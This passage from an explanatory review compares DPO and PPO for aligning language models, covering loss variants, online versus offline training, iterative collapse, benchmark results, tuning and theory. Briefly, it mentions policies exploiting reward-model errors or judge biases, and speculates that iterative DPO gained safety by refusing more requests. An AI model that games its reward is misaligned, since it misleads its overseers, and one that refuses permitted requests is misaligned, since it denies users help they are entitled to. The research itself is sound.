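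The paper's small simulation, which is more informative, had four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the data. The chosen responses first gained probability, then lost it to the two unseen responses. Long training had a similar effect on a real model when Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. Both the chosen and rejected responses lost probability. Few developers would train for so long, so these experiments are better evidence of the drift's direction than of its usual size.

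### Two changes to the loss

DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. In terms of the implicit rewards, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)-w\max(0,\,-\hat r_\theta(x,y_c))\big),$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the implicit rewards are −1 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. DPO has a margin of 2 and gives the pair a weight of only 0.12. With $w$ at 5, DPOP's margin is −3, so the weight rises to 0.95, and the upward push on the chosen response is six times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one. Once the chosen response regains its original probability, DPOP is identical to DPO.

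In a simulation by Cho and colleagues with four responses per prompt, DPOP kept the chosen response from losing probability but sometimes barely raised its probability. Probability taken from the rejected response could still go to responses outside the preference data.

Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO (BDPO), which limits how much training can gain by suppressing the rejected response. It replaces that response's probability under the policy with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities:

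$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BDPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\lambda\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

With λ at 0.5, the last fraction can't fall below one half, even if the policy never generates the rejected response. If β is 0.1, suppressing that response can therefore add at most 0.07 to the margin. Any further increase has to come from making the chosen response more likely.

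This also sets a lower bound on the chosen response's probability. The margin is zero at the start of training, so if the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the first fraction must stay at least as large as the second, which is at least $1-\lambda$. When λ is 0.5, the chosen response therefore keeps at least half of its original probability. The guarantee covers only training on a single pair, because with many pairs the average loss can fall while the loss on some of them rises.

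| | DPO | DPO with SFT term | DPOP | BDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 25.3 | 26.0 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27.5 | 26.9 | 29.0 | 30.0 |

BDPO had the best score in all three tests, but Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance. BDPO also doesn't prevent overfitting. For a single pair, its optimal policy generates the chosen response 100% of the time, whatever the value of β. In effect, BDPO moves DPO closer to SFT on the chosen responses, which is useful only if those responses are good.

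### Matching the data to the model

Changing the data can help more than changing the loss. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and safety. They treated the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They scored the results with evaluation models released with the dataset, measuring helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model from the same project.

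| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
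| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after further SFT on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The 55.4% safety rate comes from a setup that DPO's inventors advised against, in which the reference model was trained on Alpaca but the preference pairs came from elsewhere. Further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses brought the reference model's outputs closer to the preference data and raised the safety rate by 16.4 percentage points.

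Removing pairs with two unsafe responses improved both safety and helpfulness. Xu and colleagues attribute this to less noise in the data, but the result also fits Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs of the same type cause displacement. Removing pairs with two safe responses reduced helpfulness, because the model learned to be helpful from those pairs.

For iterative DPO, Xu and colleagues sampled new responses from the model that had received the extra SFT, labelled them with a reward model, and repeated the process with each round's policy as the next reference model. By the second round, 99.7% of responses were safe, which matched PPO, but they were slightly less helpful than those of the original Alpaca model. PPO from the same starting point, which is the fairest comparison, scored 4.47 on helpfulness, while iterative DPO scored −2.96. Iterative DPO may have refused more requests,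 which would make it safer but less helpful. An experiment with the first Llama model gave a similar result. Iterative DPO reached 100% safety and PPO reached 98.6%, but PPO scored much higher on helpfulness.

### The same loss with fresh responses

Comparing DPO with PPO changes many things at once. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of fresh responses by using the same loss, IPO, for both offline and online training. The experiments used four preference datasets and mostly 770-million-parameter models. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled all the data in place of human judges. The offline policies learned directly from these pairs. For online training, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then labelled new responses from the current policy.

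At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally gave better responses than offline training, and its best results were higher on all four datasets. The gap was large for summarization and helpful dialogue and smaller for the other two. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training, so poor tuning of the offline runs probably doesn't explain the gap.

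They then tested several other explanations.

- **Coverage.** They saved every response and label from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on the result. It had seen exactly the same data as the online policy, but on most datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. The exception was a set of chatbot comparisons, where it came close to the online result.
- **Response quality.** Training on pairs written by the final online policy, which was much better than the SFT model, produced only a slight improvement over the SFT model.
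- **Model size.** The gap narrowed slowly as the policy grew to 11 billion parameters, but did not close.
- **Type of loss.** With a loss that simply imitated the better response in each pair, online training still won on most datasets. In this case, however, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage did seem to explain the difference.

In the shuffling experiment, offline training on the saved data reproduces the online run if the original order is preserved, because the policy receives each batch when it would have written those responses itself. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling did. Under IPO, then, a pair seems most useful when it compares responses that the current policy is likely to write. Offline training also worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, the policy's starting point.

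Offline policies picked the preferred response in 60–70% of the dataset's pairs. Online policies did no better than chance at this but wrote better responses, which agrees with the weak link between accuracy and win rate described under overfitting. Both kinds of training made the dataset's preferred responses less likely, and offline training did so more sharply. Tang and colleagues conclude that offline training improves a model's writing much more indirectly than online training does. In offline training, the model learns to rank a fixed set of responses while becoming less likely to write most of them.

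These results come from small, older models trained with IPO, though Tang and colleagues expect similar results with DPO. They also compare policies by KL divergence rather than by the amount of compute used, which is higher for online training.

### Repeated rounds

Since slightly outdated responses did no harm in Tang and colleagues' experiment, iterative DPO should capture much of the benefit of online training if its rounds are short enough. Xu and colleagues' safety results support this, as do their dialogue tests, where iterative DPO scored between offline DPO and PPO. In competitive programming, however, iterative DPO did worse than the SFT model at all three model sizes tested, even though test cases gave nearly perfect labels for the new responses. New, accurately labelled responses are therefore not always enough for DPO to match PPO.

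Repeated rounds can also create a problem, because each policy shapes the data for the next. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse this mathematically in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, mainly for IPO. Suppose that people prefer response A to response B 60% of the time, and that the reference model gives both the same probability. With β at 0.1, one round of IPO makes A 2.7 times as likely as B, giving it 73% of the probability. If the reference model stays fixed, further rounds don't change this. If each round's policy becomes the next reference model, as in Xu and colleagues' version of iterative DPO, every round multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.7. After five rounds, the policy writes A 99% of the time, even though people prefer B 40% of the time.

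Circular preferences can cause a different failure. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 70% to 30%, the policy can keep shifting among the three responses without settling. With a fixed reference model and all responses sampled from the current policy, Chen and colleagues' formula predicts endless oscillation when β is 0.1, but not when β is 0.5.

Chen and colleagues found both patterns in simulations based on human ratings of real responses, and a similar analysis of DPO gave the same qualitative results. But they did not train any language models, and their theory assumes that every round reaches its optimum, which real training rarely does. The practical recommendations are easy to follow: using a larger β, mixing in some responses from a fixed source, and keeping the reference model tied to an early version of the policy. The last of these matters most for preserving variety,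 because if the reference model follows the policy completely, mixing in other responses slows the collapse onto a single answer but doesn't prevent it.

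## Quality of DPO and PPO models trained on the same data

PPO has beaten DPO in most direct comparisons, by a small margin for general chat and a large one for programming. The table shows the main results. In each row, both methods started from the same SFT model.

| | Starting model and data | Measure | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, HH-RLHF | Direct comparisons won (28% were ties) | 30% | 42% |
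| Xu and colleagues | Code Llama 34B, CodeContests | Problems solved | 0.0% | 22.4% |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | Tülu 2 13B, five datasets | Average score across six skills | 57.7 | 58.4 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, HH-RLHF | Win rate against SFT model | 84.3% | 80.9% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, UltraFeedback | Length-controlled win rate against SFT model | 68.7% | 72.8% |

### Dialogue

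Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge their HH-RLHF models. PPO won 58% of its comparisons with DPO, excluding ties. Iterative DPO came closer, winning 28% of its comparisons with PPO and losing 36%. The gap between PPO and DPO was much smaller than the improvement each made over the SFT model. PPO won 58% of its comparisons with the SFT model and lost 13%, while DPO won 53% and lost 16%.

On the same dataset, He and colleagues found that DPO performed better than GRPO and PPO. They trained each model three times with different random seeds and used GPT-5.2 as the judge. On average, DPO won 84.3% of comparisons with the SFT model, GRPO 81.6% and PPO 80.9%. In the single runs used to measure training costs, the figures were 84.4%, 81.6% and 79.8%.

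PPO's results varied much more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points compared with 0.5 for DPO. The average gap of 3.4 points is about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with three runs per method. The difference in spread may matter more to a developer who can do only one run.

The order reversed on UltraFeedback, where DPO's length-controlled win rate was 68.7%, PPO's was 72.8% and GRPO's was 73.3%. In a third test, which used a Llama 3.1 model and the HelpSteer3 dataset but did not include PPO, DPO was again ahead of GRPO, by 65.8% to 62.6%. He et al. conclude that neither offline preference methods nor online reinforcement learning had a consistent advantage.

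### Programming

PPO outperformed DPO by the widest margin on programming problems, where Xu and colleagues could run the model's code against test cases. On APPS, a set of problems at three levels of difficulty, PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. For iterative DPO, the researchers sampled five programs per problem and labeled them using the same tests. If none was correct, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response.

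The table shows the share of problems solved within five attempts, first for introductory problems and then for competition problems.

| Code Llama model | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0%, 2.8% | 20.9%, 1.3% | 29.4%, 2.4% |
| 13B | 33.7%, 3.6% | 33.0%, 2.8% | 36.4%, 4.6% |
| 34B | 38.6%, 3.9% | 34.2%, 3.7% | 44.4%, 9.1% |

PPO did not improve the smallest model at all, but it more than doubled the largest model's score on competition problems.

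CodeContests is harder. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and the researchers used the public tests to choose ten to submit to hidden tests. The SFT model solved 15.2% of problems, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. Iterative DPO solved 3.2%, and offline DPO solved none.

The offline DPO model was trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and after one pass it wrote meaningless fragments of code. Its score of zero looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of what DPO can do, and a larger β or an earlier checkpoint might have prevented it. But iterative DPO also scored far below the SFT model, so the problem was not limited to one run.

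These results are good evidence for using PPO when a program can check the answer, but much weaker evidence about chat. PPO had no learned reward model in these experiments, so it could not exploit a reward model's errors. The experiments therefore do not show that PPO learns better from human preferences.

### A broader set of skills

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* is the most careful comparison on ordinary preference data. It used the same pairs and prompts for both methods, drawing at most 60,908 pairs from each of five datasets. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's, in points.

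| Preference data | Average of six skills | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | +0.6 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | +1.2 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | +0.1 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | +0.3 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.2 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mean | +0.7 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 |

PPO's average score was slightly higher than DPO's on every dataset. Its apparent safety advantage comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred less safe answers. Training on that dataset made the model less safe with both methods, but more so with DPO. On the other four datasets, PPO scored 0.2 points lower than DPO on safety.

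PPO's coding advantage is more consistent, but over half of it comes from DPO making the model worse. The SFT model scored 45.1, while the PPO models averaged 46.4 and the DPO models 43.5, with the largest loss on Nectar. The decline resembles the forgetting described under overfitting, and the scores suggest that PPO did more to preserve coding ability than to improve it.

PPO models also scored 1.3 points higher than DPO models on reasoning. They were far more likely to write out intermediate steps when solving mathematics problems, which may explain the difference.

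The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of method. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Even without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, which badly reduced safety, scores still varied by 4.8 points, about seven times PPO's average advantage over DPO. A developer with a mediocre dataset would probably gain more from replacing it than from switching to PPO.

### How much depends on tuning PPO

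A poor implementation of PPO can make a model much worse. Xu and colleagues started with a basic version that used batches of 64 and added three improvements one at a time. For dialogue, the table shows scores from a separate OpenAssistant reward model. For code, it shows the share of problems solved within five attempts on APPS and within 1,000 attempts on CodeContests.

| | HH-RLHF reward | APPS, introductory | CodeContests |
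|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

Advantage normalization rescales the advantages in each batch, so a batch with unusually large values does not cause an unusually large update. Larger batches reduce the noise in each update. The last change moves the reference model slowly toward the policy, so the KL penalty doesn't hold the policy as close to its starting point.

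On APPS, basic PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model, so PPO would have looked harmful without the improvements. For dialogue, they made little difference, and basic PPO scored 0.706 compared with 0.611 for DPO on the same measure. Poor tuning of PPO therefore can't explain every result in DPO's favour.

He and colleagues also had to modify PPO to make it stable. They trained the critic for 50 steps before changing the policy, used each batch of rollouts only once, and penalized responses that did not end properly. They also replaced rewards for individual tokens with one reward per response. Their list of changes does not include larger batches or a moving reference model, so further tuning might have raised PPO's score. However, they tuned all the methods and searched more combinations of settings for DPO than for PPO.

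Published comparisons rarely measure how well DPO and PPO perform after equal tuning effort. A team may know one method well and use standard settings for the other. The number of settings tried is only a rough measure of tuning effort, because implementation changes can matter more than the learning rate or β.

### Reward models and judges

PPO's results also depend on its reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs raised PPO's accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 58%, but its average across all skills rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. DPO trained on this dataset averaged 61.0, so the larger reward model increased PPO's lead from 1.2 to 1.8 points.

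A reward model that scores higher on tests may not produce a better policy. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a wider mixture of data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank responses, from 61.0 to 79.8. But the average score of the PPO model trained with it fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.6. So developers can't rely on RewardBench to predict whether PPO will beat DPO.

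The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. On HH-RLHF, He and colleagues scored the same methods with Skywork-RM-V2, a reward model that none of the methods had used in training. PPO averaged 7.8 and DPO 6.6, whereas GPT-5.2 had ranked DPO above PPO. This may be because reward models share some biases, so a policy trained with one also scores well with another. However, Skywork did not always favor policies trained with a reward model, and it scored DPO above GRPO on HelpSteer3.

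Length may account for part of PPO's advantage in the dialogue test by Xu and colleagues, because judges often favour longer answers and PPO has sometimes lengthened responses more than DPO has. In He and colleagues' experiments, PPO's lead on UltraFeedback was slightly larger after controlling for length, so length does not explain it.

### When the two methods should differ in theory

DPO and PPO-based RLHF reach the same policy under ideal conditions, including that the model can represent the optimal policy and that the reward model can represent people's true preferences. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyse what happens when either of these two conditions fails, assuming unlimited labels and perfect optimization. They measure a policy by its true average reward minus the usual KL penalty.

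| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both methods are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot represent the optimum** | RLHF is at least as good | Either method can be better |

If the reward model is exact, RLHF finds the best policy that the language model can represent. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the preference labels, which may be a different policy. If the reward model is too limited, RLHF loses information that DPO could learn directly from the labels.

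Shi and colleagues argue that a policy's task is usually harder than a reward model's. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while a policy has to choose each token according to how good the possible continuations are, which depends on both the reward and the reference model. If the two models are the same size, the policy is therefore more likely to fall short, which favours RLHF. But developers often use a smaller reward model, which can favour DPO instead.

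Experiments with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, tested these predictions by comparing RLHF with online DPO, using another model as the source of true rewards. Freezing the first half of the policy's layers limited the policy, and training only the reward model's last block and output layer limited the reward model. RLHF did better with a limited policy and an exact reward, while DPO did better with a full policy and a limited reward model. When both were limited, RLHF did worse, probably because its reward model was especially weak.

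Shi and colleagues also use the theory to explain why PPO beat DPO in the coding experiments, where its reward was nearly perfect, but lost in the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, where its reward model was fairly weak. Their explanation is plausible, but differences in tuning and in the source of the responses could also explain these results. The theory is also hard to use for prediction, because developers have no simple way to measure which model is more limited.

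Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO, which trains on newly sampled responses, does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling method designed to bring it close to RLHF. In another case, where the policy and reward model are equally limited, online DPO beats both offline DPO and RLHF.

### An example in which DPO lowers the reward

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give a small example of what can go wrong when the policy is too limited. A model chooses among three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. It has only one adjustable parameter, θ, and chooses them with probabilities proportional to

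$$e^{\theta},\quad e^{-\theta},\quad 1.$$

Training starts with θ at zero, so the responses are equally likely. Raising θ makes A more likely relative to C, but it also makes B less likely. No value of θ can make both A and B more likely than C.

Suppose nearly all the preference pairs compare A with C, and people prefer A 73% of the time. DPO raises θ until its implicit reward matches that preference, which happens at a θ of about 1 when β is 1. RLHF with an accurate reward model moves θ to about −1 because it accounts for B's higher reward.

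| | True reward | Before training | After DPO | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 33% | 67% | 9% |
| B | 2 | 33% | 9% | 67% |
| C | 0 | 33% | 24% | 24% |
| Average reward | | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.42 |

DPO has made the best response much rarer and lowered the average reward below its starting point, even though the labels are accurate and unlimited. If nearly all the pairs had compared A with B instead, DPO would have moved θ to −0.5, and the model would have produced B 51% of the time. The mix of pairs in the dataset therefore affects DPO's solution even when every label comes from the same true rewards.

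This problem differs from poor coverage. According to a theorem summarized by Raheja and Pochhi, offline methods need data covering the responses any policy might produce, whereas online reinforcement learning needs to cover only those the best policy would produce. In the example by Gopalan and colleagues, the reference model assigns every response equal probability, but DPO still fails.

A real language model has billions of parameters and is much less constrained than the one in this example. Trade-offs between responses can still arise, but the example doesn't show how often they cause harm. The general analysis by Gopalan and colleagues also applies only when β is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point, and it assumes that RLHF learns the reward accurately.

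Their proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds a trainable correction to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty restricts the corrections to changes in reward that would not alter the RLHF solution. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% after training on UltraFeedback with DPO, and 39.3% after training on the same data with AuxDPO. This suggests DPO left room for improvement, but the experiment did not include PPO, so it does not show that PPO would have done better.

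### The number of labels needed

RLHF may also learn more from a small dataset. Shi and colleagues consider a reward that depends on only $k$ of $d$ possible features, with $n$ preference labels. Apart from constants, they find that the errors in the learned rewards shrink as

$$\text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}, \qquad \text{reward model: } \frac{k\log d}{n}.$$

If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the second expression is about 14 times smaller. The reward model can take advantage of most features being irrelevant, but DPO can't, because the policy also has to learn how good the likely continuations are after each token, which can depend on many more features.

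The proof is only suggestive for practical reward models. It covers only two-token responses and assumes the reward model is trained with an explicit search for solutions that use few features, which ordinary training doesn't do. The paper also gives a faster method with an error bound of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, but this is larger than $d/n$ when the dataset is big enough for the paper's lower bound on DPO's error to apply.

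An experiment by Shi and colleagues provides more direct support. They trained ordinary reward models and DPO models from the same GPT-2 Large model on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. As the number of pairs fell, the reward models did better than DPO's implicit reward on both general preferences and safety. This favours RLHF when labels are scarce, but only if the better reward model also produces a better policy.

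### A disputed condition for equivalence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the two methods optimize the same objective only under a further condition. For every pair, the optimal RLHF policy must give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This requires

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)}{\beta}.$$

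Suppose that 80% of people prefer the chosen response, but the reference model is 1,000 times more likely to write the rejected one. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy raises the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one by a factor of 16, which still leaves the rejected response about 60 times more likely. DPO can therefore reach its optimum while the model still favours a response that most people like less.

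However, RLHF has the same optimum, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. DPO's derivation uses only the relationship between the reward difference and the change in the two responses' relative probability. That relationship holds whichever response is more likely after training. The example shows that a strong KL penalty can preserve undesirable behavior from the reference model, but this limitation applies to both methods.

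The condition can also fail for a model that usually writes good long answers. Probability falls with length, so a long chosen response can easily be less likely than a short rejected one.

Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization, which requires a larger margin for pairs that are unlikely under the reference model. Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with this method won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, compared with 28.9% when trained with DPO. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. The larger margin may be a useful change to DPO, but these results do not support the claim that DPO and RLHF have different objectives.

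### What developers use

In 2024, Xu and colleagues noted that the developers of ChatGPT and Claude had used PPO, while many of the best results on academic benchmarks came from DPO. DPO remained common among open models in 2025, including Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, but many recent systems for training models to reason use GRPO.

The Tülu 3 team used DPO for general preferences and PPO mainly for checkable answers. This fits the comparisons above, in which PPO gained little on general preference data but much more when it could learn from test results. That decision and the Llama 3 team's choice of DPO are weaker evidence about which method would produce the best model with an unlimited budget, since both teams considered training costs.
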